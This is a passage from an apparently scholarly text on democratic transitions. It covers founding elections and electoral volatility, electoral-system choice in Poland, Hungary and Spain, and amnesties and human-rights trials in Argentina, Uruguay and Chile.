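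Their argument fits the 1990s well. Poland, Hungary and the Czech lands moved ahead of Bulgaria and Romania, where the old elite kept control. But Hungary's opposition became dominant with little mass protest, which supports McFaul more than Bunce. Romania's uprising was enormous but had no organization to represent it. The argument also assumes that the winning democrats will remain democrats. Fidesz belonged to the uncompromising opposition of 1989, and two decades later it used its dominance to write rules in its own favor.

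The speed of a regime's collapse is a poor guide to the quality of the outcome in these cases. The regimes in Czechoslovakia and Romania both collapsed within two weeks, but Czechoslovakia's Civic Forum had known dissidents who could negotiate within days, whereas repression in Romania had left nobody comparable. Prior organization therefore explains who wrote the first rules better than speed does. The former ruling parties also mattered, because those in Poland and Hungary accepted defeat and later returned to office through normal elections, while those in Bulgaria and Romania began the new era in power.

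None of these explanations fully accounts for Slovakia. Communist rule collapsed there in the same twelve days as in the Czech lands, and the two shared federal institutions and had similar opposition movements. But from 1994 to 1998, Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar used the secret service and state television against his opponents. The hope of joining the European Union helped his rivals unite and defeat him, and it later encouraged reforms in Bulgaria and Romania. That incentive weakened after countries joined, and Hungary had been a member for six years when Fidesz won its first two-thirds majority.

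## First free elections and the parties they left behind

The negotiators of 1989 could set the date and rules of an election but not its result, and political scientists had reason to think that the first result might last for decades. Lipset and Rokkan (1967) had observed in *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments* that Western European party systems in the 1960s still reflected the social conflicts of the 1920s. In many countries the parties were older than most of their voters. If party systems in the new democracies "froze" in the same way, the winners of the first free election would have an advantage that later rivals might never overcome.

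### The freezing argument

Lipset and Rokkan trace Europe's parties to four conflicts, which they call cleavages. Nation-building set central governments against outlying regions and minorities, and against the churches, above all over control of schools. Industrialization set landowners against industrialists and workers against employers. As the vote spread to all adults, existing parties recruited the new voters and surrounded them with unions, youth groups, newspapers and sports clubs. Parties that arrived later found few people left to recruit and had to compete under electoral laws the older parties had written.

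This reasoning applies poorly to the 1970s and 1980s. It depends on parties having brought people into politics for the first time and then organized much of their social life, and few of the parties that competed after the recent dictatorships had done either.

O'Donnell and Schmitter claim that a first election moves power from the street to the parties. This can be true even if the winning parties do not last. A movement can fill a square with protesters without having candidates in every district or a position on taxes, but it needs these to win a national election.

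### Three surprising results

Manuel Fraga, whose conservatives won only 16 seats, was among those who misjudged Spain's election of June 1977. In the same 1967 volume as Lipset and Rokkan's essay, the sociologist Juan Linz had used Italian voting patterns to project a Spanish party system with a large Christian democratic party. José María Gil-Robles, whose party had been the largest in parliament in 1933, was one of the leaders of the Christian democratic federation in 1977, but it won little more than 1 per cent of the vote and no seats. The Communists had done more than anyone to organize workers against Franco, but they won 9 per cent, while the Socialists, who had been much less active inside Spain, won 29 per cent.

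In East Germany, a poll in early February 1990 gave the Social Democrats more than half of the vote. This seemed plausible because Saxony and Thuringia had been strongholds of the German labour movement before 1933. In the election on 18 March, the Social Democrats won 22 per cent. The Christian Democrats, who had spent forty years as a satellite of the Communists, won 41 per cent, and their alliance as a whole won 48. Alliance 90, which included New Forum and other groups that had led the protests of the previous autumn, won 2.9 per cent and 12 of the 400 seats.

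Bulgaria's main opposition, the Union of Democratic Forces, expected to win the June 1990 election, and hundreds of thousands of people came to its final rally in Sofia. The Socialists, as the Communists now called themselves, won 47 per cent of the vote and 211 of the 400 seats, while the Union won 36 per cent of the vote. Many of the Union's supporters could not believe the count because hardly anyone they knew had voted Socialist.

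Protest crowds are a poor sample of the electorate because they show how strongly some people feel, whereas an election gives equal weight to voters who never protested. In East Germany, Alliance 90 won about 336,000 votes, which is within the range of estimates for the crowd at a single rally in East Berlin on 4 November 1989. In Bulgaria, the opposition won Sofia and most other large cities but lost the countryside, where the Socialists still had an organization in almost every village.

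The main issue had also changed between the protests and the election. In the autumn of 1989 East Germans could unite against one-party rule without agreeing on what should follow, but by March they were deciding how quickly to join West Germany. Many of New Forum's founders hoped to reform a separate East German state first, but most voters did not. The Christian Democrats promised rapid unification and campaigned with West German money and the help of the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl. Poland's Solidarity did both lead a mobilization and win an election, but as a former mass union it had local networks that few protest movements have.

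Bulgaria also shows that street protest may remain influential after an election. President Petar Mladenov resigned in July 1990, after student protests over a video in which he seemed to call for tanks against demonstrators. In November, a general strike brought down the Socialist government after less than six months in office, although the party still had a majority in the assembly.

### How to measure electoral volatility

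Electoral volatility is the net share of the vote that changes parties between two elections. The usual measure, which the Danish political scientist Mogens Pedersen introduced in 1979, adds up every party's gain or loss, ignoring the sign, and divides by two:

V = ½ Σ |pᵢ(t+1) − pᵢ(t)|

Here pᵢ(t) is the percentage of the vote for party i at election t. Dividing by two avoids counting each shifted point twice, as one party's gain and another's loss. The result runs from 0, when every party repeats its score, to 100, when new parties take every vote. Spain's elections of 1979 and 1982 give an example.

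| Party | 1979 (%) | 1982 (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCD (Suárez's centrists) | 34.8 | 6.8 | −28.0 |
| Socialists | 30.4 | 48.1 | +17.7 |
| Alianza Popular and allies | 6.1 | 26.4 | +20.3 |
| Communists | 10.8 | 4.0 | −6.8 |
| All others | 17.9 | 14.7 | −3.2 |

The absolute changes add up to 76.0, so volatility, which is half that sum, was 38.0. The true figure is higher because the last row combines small parties whose gains and losses cancelled out. The measure also doesn't count voters who switched between parties in opposite directions.

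Volatility can arise when voters move between existing parties or when parties enter and leave. The UCD dissolved in 1983, so at the next election its 6.8 per cent of the vote counted as exit and added half of that, 3.4 points, to volatility. *Revisiting Electoral Volatility in Post-Communist Countries* (Powell and Tucker 2013) sets out rules for separating the two kinds, because a country where votes swing between two familiar parties differs greatly from one where half the parties are new.

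*The Volatility of Volatility* (Casal Bértoa, Deegan-Krause and Haughton 2016) compares thirteen studies and finds thirteen different volatility scores for Poland's first pair of elections, from about 19 to about 47. Most of the disagreement comes from how the studies treat parties that split, merge or change their names. In Slovakia, average volatility is 47 if every altered party counts as new, 31 if each is matched only with its largest successor, and just under 20 if all the fragments count together. Differences of a few points between countries therefore mean little.

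### What the measurements show

The differences between regions are larger than that. *Secuencias políticas y estabilización de la competencia partidista* (Mainwaring and Zoco, 2007) covers 47 countries, mostly up to about 2002. *The Vote Share of New and Young Parties* (Mainwaring, Gervasoni and España-Nájera, 2010) covers 58 and separately calculates new parties' share of the vote. The table gives simple averages of their country figures, with the number of countries in brackets.

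| Region | Volatility, 47-country sample | Volatility, 58-country sample | Vote for new parties, 58-country sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Europe (Greece, Portugal, Spain) | 14.2 (3) | 14.8 (3) | 3.3 |
| Latin America | 25.6 (8) | 23.1 (13) | 8.4 |
| Eastern Europe, including former Soviet states | 44.1 (11) | 41.1 (9) | 19.0 |

Mainwaring and Zoco find almost no decline in volatility after a country's first elections, although the freezing argument implies that it should start high and fall as voters become attached to parties. Volatility between the first two elections was only about one point above a country's long-run average. Volatility depended instead on when democracy began, averaging 9.4 in the oldest democracies, 17.0 in those founded between 1946 and 1976, and 36.6 in those founded later.

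They attribute the difference to what parties did for people. Early parties helped workers and others win the vote and gave them a social identity, whereas candidates in newer democracies could reach voters through television without building an organization. In 1988 Fernando Henrique Cardoso, then a Brazilian senator, told one of them that owning a television network was more useful for winning office than having a party.

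The effect of a regime's starting date may partly reflect a communist past. Eleven of the 21 newest regimes in the sample were post-communist, and Communist rule had destroyed the independent unions, churches' associations and parties on which voters' loyalties might have rested. Without those eleven, the average for the newest group falls from 36.6 to 28.2, which is still well above 17.0, so communism explains only part of the gap.

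Separating the two kinds of volatility gives a more hopeful picture of Eastern Europe. An early version of Powell and Tucker's work used 80 elections in 21 post-communist countries. Tucker (2009) reports in *Rethinking Electoral Volatility* that party turnover declined over time, while switching between existing parties did not. The causes are much less clear. Powell and Tucker found that most earlier explanations did not hold up in a larger dataset, and they linked party entry and exit to long-term economic recovery. That link turned out to depend on a miscalculated figure for Bosnia and Herzegovina.

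Later studies show little sign of a general freeze in party systems. *Electoral Volatility in Latin America* (2018) finds that volatility has persisted there since the transitions. *Does the Iron Curtain Still Exist?* (Emanuele, Chiaramonte and Soare, 2018) examines 31 European party systems since 1990 and finds that East and West are converging, mainly because the West has become less stable.

### Spain after 2015 and Chile after 2017

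Spain's party system looked fixed for about thirty years, but the pattern began with the third free election rather than the first. The Union of the Democratic Centre (UCD) won in 1977 and 1979 and then collapsed. From 1982 the main contest was between the Socialists and Fraga's party, which became the People's Party (PP) in 1989. Together they won 84 per cent of the vote in 2008.

In May 2011, during the financial crisis, protesters occupied squares across Spain, and many chanted that the politicians did not represent them. Six months later the PP won an absolute majority, another case in which the protesters and the electorate differed. The protests eventually affected elections through Podemos, a left-wing party founded in 2014. In December 2015 Podemos and its allies won 21 per cent, the liberal party Ciudadanos won 14, and the combined share of the two old parties fell to 51 per cent.

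The two old parties' combined vote share fell further, to 45 per cent, in April 2019, when the radical right party Vox entered parliament. Ciudadanos won 57 seats in that election but did not stand in 2023, when the old parties' share recovered to 65 per cent. They had lost their near-monopoly but still finished first and second.

Chile's party system changed more deeply. Under the two-seat districts, the centre-left and the right won 116 of the 120 seats in the lower house in 2013. In 2017, the first election under proportional representation, a new left-wing alliance, the Broad Front, won 20 of the 155 seats. Four years later its candidate, Gabriel Boric, faced José Antonio Kast in the presidential run-off, and neither came from the two coalitions that had governed since 1990. The Christian Democrats, the largest party in 1989 with 26 per cent of the vote, won about 4 per cent that year.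 In 2025 Evelyn Matthei, the traditional right's candidate and the daughter of the air force commander who had conceded Pinochet's defeat in 1988, finished fifth.

The electoral reform helped new parties turn votes into seats, but the old ones had been losing support for years. The two-seat districts had kept the distribution of seats more stable than voters' loyalties. Voting became voluntary in 2012, and fewer than half of registered voters took part in the next general election.

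### Parties that outlived their dictatorships

James Loxton, in *Authoritarian Successor Parties* (2015), finds that the parties of former dictatorships have been prominent in nearly three-quarters of the democracies established since the mid-1970s, and that voters have returned them to office in more than half. Many people had expected these parties to disappear. Loxton argues that they inherit advantages from the old regime, such as a known name, local branches, business donors and patronage networks. They also inherit its reputation, which can lose them votes.

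In Chile, Jaime Guzmán's Independent Democratic Union drew on mayors Pinochet had appointed and on groups it had organized in poor neighbourhoods under military rule. By 2001 it was the country's largest party. Spain's PP rose more slowly. It began with Franco's former ministers and 8 per cent of the vote in 1977, and entered government only in 1996, under leaders too young to have served Franco.

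Anna Grzymala-Busse compared the Communist successor parties in Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic in *Redeeming the Communist Past* (2002). She found that their success depended largely on skills their leaders had acquired before 1989. In Poland and Hungary, the ruling parties had promoted reformers and negotiated with critics, so their leaders knew how to win over people who disliked them. These leaders quickly broke with the past, centralized their parties and campaigned as competent managers. Both parties were back in government by 1994. Czech Communist leaders had little such experience. They kept the party's name and most of its members, and other parties excluded them from government.

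The reinvented parties' success was fragile. In *Hoist on Their Own Petards?* (2019), Grzymala-Busse argued that these parties had based their whole appeal on competence and honesty, so corruption scandals and economic failures hurt them badly. Poland's post-Communists fell from 41 per cent of the vote in 2001 to 11 per cent in 2005, while the unreformed Czech party held seats in parliament until 2021.

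A party that can win elections gives the old elites a reason to accept democracy. It partly solves the commitment problem because they can defend their interests in parliament without depending on appointed senators or constitutional clauses. In Chile, however, the right also used its seats to protect the appointed senators and the other rules Pinochet had left behind.

### First votes and older loyalties

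Uruguay offers the clearest evidence that a first election can reveal loyalties that already existed. Between the last election before the dictatorship, in 1971, and the one that ended it, in 1984, the Colorado Party's share of the vote stayed at 41 per cent. The National Party fell from 40 to 35 per cent, and the left-wing Broad Front rose from 18 to 21. The vote changed less over eleven years of military rule than it does from one election to the next in most new democracies.

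Spain fits this pattern in part. Its Socialist Party dates from 1879 and the Basque Nationalist Party from 1895, and both returned with large followings after four decades of dictatorship. But the Catholics who voted for Gil-Robles in 1933 did not return to him, so a social division can survive without preserving any particular party. East Germany fits badly, because workers there preferred the Christian Democrats, and the Social Democrats won only about 10 per cent in the district of Dresden.

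Scholars of Chile disagree over which influence was stronger. J. Samuel Valenzuela and Timothy Scully found in 1997 that the left, centre and right each had roughly the same support as before the 1973 coup. Mariano Torcal and Scott Mainwaring replied in 2003 that class now mattered less and opinions of Pinochet's regime more. That would make the 1988 plebiscite the true founding vote. Its division between Yes and No organized Chilean politics for about 25 years, a much shorter period than the one Lipset and Rokkan described.

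Older party loyalties therefore explain the lasting results better than the first election does, at least where parties from before the dictatorship could revive. Where no such parties had existed, the first winners often disappeared, but the instability tended to persist. Mainwaring and Zoco find a correlation of 0.58 between a country's electoral volatility across its first pair of elections and across its seventh pair. This may reflect lasting social conditions as much as the first vote, since volatility was about five points lower for every additional tenth of the workforce in industry, mining, construction and transport.

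## How negotiators chose electoral rules without knowing their own support

Many of the parties that misjudged founding elections had helped write the rules for them. They had to agree how votes would become seats before anyone knew how much support each side had. The negotiators in Warsaw, Budapest and Madrid had only polls, old results and guesswork. Some outgoing rulers avoided this problem. Pinochet's government designed Chile's two-seat districts after the 1988 plebiscite had measured its support, and Brazil's generals could replace a rule that had failed them in one election before they held the next.

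### Proportional representation as insurance

Under single-member plurality, each district elects one person, the candidate with the most votes. A party can win most of the seats with well under half of the vote if its opponents are divided, but it can also win almost no seats if it comes second almost everywhere. Under proportional representation, each district elects several people, and parties receive seats roughly in proportion to their votes.

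Suppose party A competes with B and C for 100 seats, and B always gets twice as many votes as C. The plurality column below uses the cube rule, a rough approximation in which the ratio of two parties' seats is the cube of the ratio of their votes. Real results also depend on where each party's voters live.

| Party A's vote | Seats under proportional representation | Seats under plurality |
|---|---|---|
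| 45% | 45 | 62 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 |
| 30% | 30 | 19 |
| 40% | 40 | 47 |
| 50% | 50 | 75 |
| Average of the last four rows | 35 | 36 |

If A is sure of 45 per cent of the vote, it should insist on plurality, which gives it 17 more seats than proportional representation would. If it thinks that 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent are equally likely, plurality still gives it very slightly more seats on average, but proportional representation is much safer. A would then win at least 20 seats, whereas plurality could leave it with four.

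Whether that safety is worth what A gives up for it depends on how much A fears a disaster. If the value of seats to A rises with the square root of their number, so that each extra seat matters less than the one before, the plurality gamble is worth as much to A as 30 guaranteed seats, and the proportional one as much as 34. Former rulers who expect prosecution after a crushing defeat have good reason to think this way, as does a new party that would disappear without seats. A party that cares only about governing alone may sensibly take the plurality gamble.

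### From Rokkan to Colomer

Stein Rokkan used similar reasoning to explain why much of Western Europe adopted proportional representation in the early twentieth century. Workers' parties wanted to enter parliament, while the weaker of the old parties feared that millions of new voters would vote them out. In *Setting the Rules of the Game*, Boix (1999) objects that Britain also gave all adults the vote but kept plurality voting.

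Boix argues that whether the old parties choose proportional rules depends on whether their voters can unite behind one of them. In his model, voters are spread evenly from left to right. Once everyone can vote, the Socialists attract just over half of them, and the Liberals and Conservatives about a quarter each. Voters who want to stop the Socialists cannot tell which old party to support, so the Socialists would win easily under plurality, and both old parties prefer proportional rules. If one old party is clearly ahead of the other, it can expect to absorb the other's voters and has no reason to change the system. The British Conservatives were in this position after the Liberals split during the First World War.

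There are other explanations for the same period. Cusack, Iversen and Soskice (2007) link electoral systems to how each country organized its economy. *The Party Politics of Electoral System Choice* (Emmenegger and Walter 2026) examines other defences available to threatened parties, including electoral alliances, districts of unequal size and gerrymandering.

Arend Lijphart extended Rokkan's argument to Eastern Europe in 1992. He expected proportional representation where the old rulers feared for their future but could still bargain, and where ethnic minorities needed a voice. He thought Hungarians' distrust of parties had favoured single-member districts, in which people vote for a person. Barbara Geddes (1995) stressed politicians' careers, arguing that those who are well known prefer lists on which voters can choose individual candidates. Hollander (2017), in *Democratic Transition and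 Electoral Choice*, replies to Lijphart that Poles distrusted parties too, yet Poland adopted proportional representation. Poland also did so only in 1991, whereas the law its Communists negotiated in 1989 used majority voting, which is hard to explain if threatened rulers seek proportional representation as protection.

The most general version of the theory is Josep Colomer's "micro-mega rule". Large parties want small assemblies and districts with few seats, which shut out competitors, and small parties want the opposite. In *The Strategy and History of Electoral System Choice*, Colomer assumes that most politicians dislike risk, so they should move towards proportional rules whenever they are unsure of winning.

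In *It's Parties That Choose Electoral Systems*, Colomer tests this by calculating the "effective number" of parties in 219 elections in 87 countries. This is 1 divided by the sum of the squared vote shares, so two equal parties count as 2, but a party with 90 per cent and another with 10 count as only 1.2. Countries that switched from majority to proportional or mixed rules had an average of 3.9 effective parties before the switch, compared with 2.8 in countries holding their first elections under majority rules. Colomer estimates that the probability of a switch rises from about 27 per cent with one effective party to about 61 per cent with four.

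Colomer's work is good evidence that party systems shape electoral rules as well as the reverse. The evidence is weaker for founding elections, because a country leaving a long dictatorship has no recent free vote that shows how much support each party had. Colomer has to use the results of the first election to infer what the parties had expected, and the new rules had already influenced those results.

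Josephine Andrews and Robert Jackman raised a more basic objection in "Strategic Fools" (2005). Theories of this kind assume that parties can predict roughly how each rule would affect them. Andrews and Jackman argued that parties often choose wrongly under extreme uncertainty, so the rule a party supported may reveal little about its interests.

### Poland's reserved seats and free Senate

The Polish round table divided the 460 seats of the lower house, the Sejm, before anyone voted.

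| Group | Seats |
|---|---|
| Communists | 173 |
| Peasant Party (allied with the Communists) | 76 |
| Democratic Party (allied with the Communists) | 27 |
| Catholic groups close to the government | 23 |
| Open to candidates from outside these parties | 161 |

The first four groups had 299 seats, or 65 per cent. The Communists bargained hardest over this share because the Sejm would need a two-thirds vote to override the new Senate, and 299 votes would be eight short if every deputy was present. General Kiszczak, the interior minister, asked for a three-fifths threshold instead but did not get it. Stanisław Ciosek, who designed the 65–35 split, told Hayden that the gap was a deliberate gamble, since each side hoped to win the missing votes from the other (*The Collapse of Communist Power in Poland*).

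They gave the Senate much less thought. Aleksander Kwaśniewski, a young minister who later became president, offered free elections to it in the private talks at Magdalenka without consulting his colleagues. Most provinces would elect two senators by absolute majority, with a second round where necessary. Three experts sympathetic to the government saw the danger:

- Jerzy Wiatr suggested giving each voter only one vote, so that the second seat in a province might go to the Communists.
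- Stanisław Gebethner drafted a proportional system with 13 large districts.
- Andrzej Werblan, a former Politburo member, predicted a complete collapse. He wrote to the prime minister, Mieczysław Rakowski, on 17 March to recommend the proportional system Poland had used before the war.

The leadership rejected all three proposals. Gebethner recalls a Politburo member explaining that the provincial party secretaries expected to win under majority voting. According to Werblan, party headquarters was counting on 64 of the 100 Senate seats.

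This confidence rested partly on bad data. In the countryside, officials had often let one person vote for a whole family, and the leaders took the resulting high turnout as a sign of rural support. In a January survey, 26 per cent of respondents said that the party served society well, but about 30 per cent of people refused to answer such surveys, and others doubted that their answers were secret. By April, only 15 per cent of those willing to state a preference said they would vote for the government side. Rakowski later admitted he had assumed that undecided voters would vote for it too. General Jaruzelski told Hayden, "We were used to winning the election no matter what!"

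The ballot also hurt the Communists. Voters crossed out the names they rejected, as in earlier Communist elections, and Solidarity used its television time to show them how. Thirty-five prominent figures, including Rakowski, stood unopposed on a national list, but each needed more than half of the votes, and on 4 June 33 of them fell short. The law had no second round for this list, so the authorities changed the law before the next vote on 18 June to let other candidates fill the seats. The Communists also split their vote by running 186 candidates for the 100 Senate seats, while Solidarity ran 100. With about 70 per cent of the vote, Solidarity won all 161 open seats in the Sejm and 99 in the Senate.

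Kaminski (1999), in *How Communism Could Have Been Saved*, recalculated the result under other rules. The Communist side had about a quarter of the vote, and in districts of three or four seats, almost any proportional formula would have given it roughly that share of the freely contested seats. Kaminski prefers the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates and a winner's surplus votes pass to the next choice. He argues that both sides would have accepted it and that the power-sharing deal might then have survived.

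The seat counts in the Sejm make this plausible. In August the Peasant and Democratic parties deserted the Communists, and their 103 deputies and Solidarity's 161 made 264, well above the 231 needed for a majority. If government-backed candidates had won a quarter of the open seats, Solidarity would have had about 121, and the same alliance would have been seven votes short. The Catholic groups or a few rebellious Communists could have supplied the missing votes. But the Peasant and Democratic parties might also have stayed loyal to the Communists if the defeat had been milder.

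Hayden concludes that the Communists wanted to keep power and lost it through mistakes. This supports Andrews and Jackman, although the leaders had an accurate forecast from people they had reason to trust and ignored it. They behaved like party A when it is sure of 45 per cent, so their choice was consistent with the theory of self-interest but rested on a false belief about their support.

### Hungary's mixed system

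Hungary's negotiators hedged in choosing electoral rules. According to the ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, the parties that had existed before Communist rule, such as the Social Democrats and Christian Democrats, wanted proportional representation with county lists, which Hungary had used in 1945 and 1947. The Communists preferred single-member districts, where they hoped that well-known local candidates would attract more votes than the party's name.

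Benoit and Schiemann (2001), in *Institutional choice in new democracies*, reconstruct the bargaining and find that, with minor exceptions, the parties judged each proposal by how many seats they expected it to bring them. They tended to change position when they learned more about their chances. Opposition victories in several parliamentary by-elections that summer gave them new information and made single-member districts look riskier for the Communists.

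The two sides agreed on 152 single-member seats, 152 from county lists and 70 from a national list that would compensate parties for wasted votes. The sitting parliament, whose members mostly represented single-member districts, then raised the number of single-member seats to 176 and cut the national list to 58. IFES, which sent a team to assess the law that November, judged it technically solid but fairly complex.

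In the spring of 1990 the Democratic Forum won 25 per cent of the list vote but 114 of the 176 single-member seats, which gave it 42 per cent of parliament. The former Communists, now called Socialists, won only one district. They owed their other 32 seats to the lists that their opponents had demanded. The Polish Communists had misjudged single-member districts just as badly, but had refused the kind of protection that compromise gave the Socialists.

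### Spain's small districts

The electoral law that the Spanish government issued by decree in March 1977 followed its bargain with Alianza Popular over provincial districts. Each of the 50 provinces received two seats plus about one for every 144,500 inhabitants, and the African cities of Ceuta and Melilla received one each. Thinly populated Soria had one deputy for roughly every 35,000 people, while Madrid had one for about every 135,000.

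The law used the d'Hondt formula, which divides each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on and awards the seats to the highest results. In a three-seat province where the UCD has 45 per cent, the Socialists 27 and Alianza Popular 12, the three highest figures are 45, 27 and 22.5 (half of 45), so the UCD takes two of the three seats. With Madrid's 32 seats, the same votes would produce a nearly proportional result, but the average district had fewer than seven.

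Suárez's UCD was strongest in the small rural provinces, and it won 47 per cent of the seats with 34 per cent of the vote. The party did not yet exist when the government made the bargain in November 1976, so nobody could have calculated its advantage exactly. But a government that controlled the provincial administration could expect to do well in the countryside. Alianza Popular had also expected to do well there, but it won less than 5 per cent of the seats with 8 per cent of the vote under the rules it had fought for.

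### Who changed the rules later

Spain has kept this system almost intact. The 1978 constitution made the province the electoral district, and a 1985 law preserved most of the rest. Self-interest explains this well, because the system favoured whichever party came first, and that party was best placed to change the law. In 1982, for example, the Socialists won 58 per cent of the seats with 48 per cent of the vote. The system hurt smaller parties with scattered support the most. In 2008 the United Left won two seats with about 970,000 votes, while the Basque Nationalists, whose votes were nearly all in three provinces, won six with about 306,000.

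*Institutional change and persistence* (Benoit and Hayden, 2004) reports that Polish parties changed the electoral rules before every election from 1991 to 2001, and explains the changes by each party's wish for more seats. In 1991 Solidarity had broken up and nobody knew which parties were strong, so parliament adopted a very proportional law, as Colomer's theory predicts. Two years later the larger parties added thresholds of 5 per cent for parties and 8 per cent for coalitions. Many of these larger parties came from Solidarity, but the post-Communists benefited most, winning 37 per cent of the seats with 20 per cent of the vote.

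Kaminski's later article, *Do Parties Benefit from Electoral Manipulation?* (2002), finds that between 1989 and 1993 Polish parties supported the law that would have given them the most seats only about as often as they supported its closest competitor, even though they were trying to gain seats. They improved with experience. Before the 2001 election the governing centre-right, expecting to lose, adopted a formula that favoured medium-sized parties. The post-Communists won 41 per cent of the vote but fell 15 seats short of a majority.

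Hungary's system survived with small changes until 2011, when Fidesz rewrote it alone. The new law cut parliament to 199 seats, filled 106 of them from single-member districts and abolished the second round, which had allowed opponents to unite behind one candidate. It also added district winners' surplus votes to their parties' national totals. In 2014 Fidesz won 45 per cent of the list vote and two-thirds of the seats.

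That calculation worked for three elections, until the same rules gave Tisza its own two-thirds majority in 2026. Tisza's plan for a more proportional system is harder to explain by self-interest, since the party would be giving up seats at the height of its support. The plan makes more sense as insurance against Fidesz or another rival winning the next landslide.

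## Amnesties and trials in Argentina, Uruguay and Chile

Officers who had ordered torture and killings could go to prison if tried, a more serious threat than losing seats under an unfavorable electoral rule. They therefore had strong reasons to demand immunity, and a promise of it could persuade them to give up power. This is an extreme case of the commitment problem because the promise has to hold for as long as the officers live and binds victims and later voters who never agreed to it.

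The armed forces of Argentina, Uruguay and Chile took power between 1973 and 1976 and helped one another hunt down exiles. They had very different amounts of bargaining power when they left government.

### Argentina: trial, revolt and pardon

The Argentine junta had little to bargain with after losing the Falklands war in June 1982. That November it asked the parties for an agreement that would have ruled out investigations, and they refused. In September 1983, five weeks before the founding election, it granted itself an amnesty. The Peronist candidate, Ítalo Luder, thought the amnesty's legal effects were irreversible. Raúl Alfonsín of the Radical Civic Union promised to annul it and won with 52 per cent of the vote. Congress annulled the amnesty that December.

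Alfonsín wanted to try those who had given the orders and those who had gone beyond them, but not those who had merely obeyed. He had nine former junta members prosecuted, and a commission he appointed documented 8,960 disappearances. When a military court stalled, a civilian court took over the case and heard more than 800 witnesses between April and August 1985. In December it sentenced Jorge Videla and Emilio Massera to life imprisonment, gave three others between four and a half and 17 years, and acquitted four.

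The judges also called for the prosecution of lower-ranking officers, which threatened Alfonsín's plan to limit the trials. In December 1986 Congress passed the Full Stop Law, which gave victims and prosecutors 60 days to bring new cases. According to *Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019), the deadline unintentionally increased the number of claims. At Easter 1987 an officer refused to appear in court, and rebels occupied the infantry school at Campo de Mayo, near Buenos Aires. Huge crowds came out to defend the government, but few army units would move against the rebels. Alfonsín went to the base and persuaded them to surrender. In June, Congress passed the Due Obedience Law, which presumed that officers up to lieutenant colonel had only followed orders. It did not cover rape or the theft of prisoners' children.

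More revolts followed in January and December 1988. In October 1989, Alfonsín's Peronist successor, Carlos Menem, pardoned most of the senior officers still facing trial. Loyal troops crushed another revolt in December 1990. Later that month, Menem pardoned Videla, Massera and other convicted commanders.

These revolts are the best evidence for the view that trials endanger a new democracy. But three of the four came after the Due Obedience Law, so concessions did not bring immediate calm. By then the rebels were also fighting over who should lead the army. Menem ended the revolts by finding troops who would fire on the rebels.

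The exception for stolen children later allowed prosecutors to resume prosecutions, and a judge had Videla arrested again in 1998. Congress annulled the Full Stop and Due Obedience laws in August 2003, and the Supreme Court struck them down in 2005. La Voz de San Justo's *A 50 años de la dictadura militar* (2026) lists two other decisive rulings. In 2004 the court held that crimes against humanity have no time limit for prosecution, and in 2007 it declared the pardons of military officers unconstitutional.

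The special prosecutors' running count, Procuraduría de Crímenes contra la Humanidad's *Estado actual del proceso de juzgamiento de crímenes contra la humanidad* (2026), gives these totals for 16 June 2026:

- Of 3,902 people investigated, courts had convicted 1,245 and acquitted 250.
- Another 1,261 had died before a verdict, slightly more than the number convicted.
- Of the 519 in detention, 440 were under house arrest.
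- Of 720 cases, 365 had reached a verdict and 281 were still under investigation.

The number of convictions had risen by 37 since the prosecutors' December 2025 report. *Trials into crimes against humanity press on amid political tensions* (Grainger, 2026) names ageing suspects, slow courts and political pressure as the main threats to the trials. President Javier Milei's government has criticized the trials, and in 2024 it dismissed the defence ministry staff who searched military archives for evidence. It has not stopped the courts, but delays may let many suspects escape punishment, as an amnesty would.

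### Uruguay: an amnesty that voters kept

Uruguay's military lost a plebiscite on its proposed constitution in 1980 but remained united. On 3 August 1984 it reached an agreement at the Naval Club in Montevideo with the Colorado Party and the left-wing Broad Front. The National Party stayed out because its main leader was in prison, according to the encyclopedia entry *Naval Club, Pact of the*. The agreement confirmed elections for that November.

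Whether Uruguay's 1984 pact included immunity for the military is still disputed. Human Rights Watch wrote only that people believed it included a promise not to prosecute, and politicians who took part denied making one. General Gregorio Álvarez, who was president at the time, later told the UN Human Rights Committee that the pact had provided for both the March 1985 amnesty for political prisoners and the December 1986 law that protected the military. Álvarez was challenging his own prosecution, so he had a clear interest in saying this. But the 1986 law itself traced the end of prosecutions to "the logic of the events" that followed the pact.

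Parliament passed that law, the Expiry Law, when officers were about to defy court summonses. It ended the state's power to punish soldiers and police for political crimes committed before March 1985. JURIST's *Uruguay voters reject referendum to end amnesty for dictator-era rights abuses* (2009) explains that judges had to let the government decide whether the law covered each case. Until 2005, presidents nearly always said it did. The first Broad Front government then began to exclude some cases, including killings in Argentina and crimes by civilians and senior commanders. Courts convicted Álvarez in 2009 and the former civilian dictator Juan María Bordaberry in 2010, while the law was still in force.

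Opponents of the Expiry Law twice collected enough signatures for a national vote. In April 1989 about 56 per cent voted to keep the law. In October 2009 a proposal to annul it won about 48 per cent, short of the majority it needed, although the Broad Front won a majority in parliament on the same day. A week earlier the Supreme Court had found the law unconstitutional in the case of Nibia Sabalsagaray, whom soldiers had allegedly murdered in 1974, but the ruling applied only to her case.

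In February 2011 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in the case of María Claudia García de Gelman. Agents had abducted her in Buenos Aires in 1976, when she was pregnant, and taken her to Montevideo, where she gave birth and disappeared. The court held that the Expiry Law could not block investigation or punishment, even though voters had upheld it twice, because majorities cannot vote away the rights of victims, who are usually few. The legal theorist Roberto Gargarella objected that the judges had treated a law passed by an elected parliament and upheld by voters much like a dictator's amnesty for himself. Uruguay is unusual because a majority of voters honored a promise that others had made, and the victims still had reason to feel cheated.

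In October 2011 parliament passed a law restoring the state's power to punish these crimes. Burt, Fried Amilivia and Lessa (2015), in *La sociedad civil y el resurgir de la lucha contra la impunidad*, treat it as part of a civil-society struggle that began in 1986. But in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that key parts of the new law could not apply to past crimes, and its later decisions have shifted as its membership changed. *From cautious optimism to backlash* describes how the early momentum behind the Gelman ruling faded as opposition to it grew. Prosecutors have continued to win convictions, partly by arguing that the time limits did not run while the Expiry Law blocked prosecutions.

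### Chile: how judges worked around the amnesty

Chile's junta decreed its own amnesty in April 1978, twelve years before it left office. The amnesty covered crimes committed between the 1973 coup and 10 March 1978, the period with the most killings. Under pressure from the United States, the junta excluded the murder of Orlando Letelier, a former minister whom its agents had killed with a car bomb in Washington in 1976.

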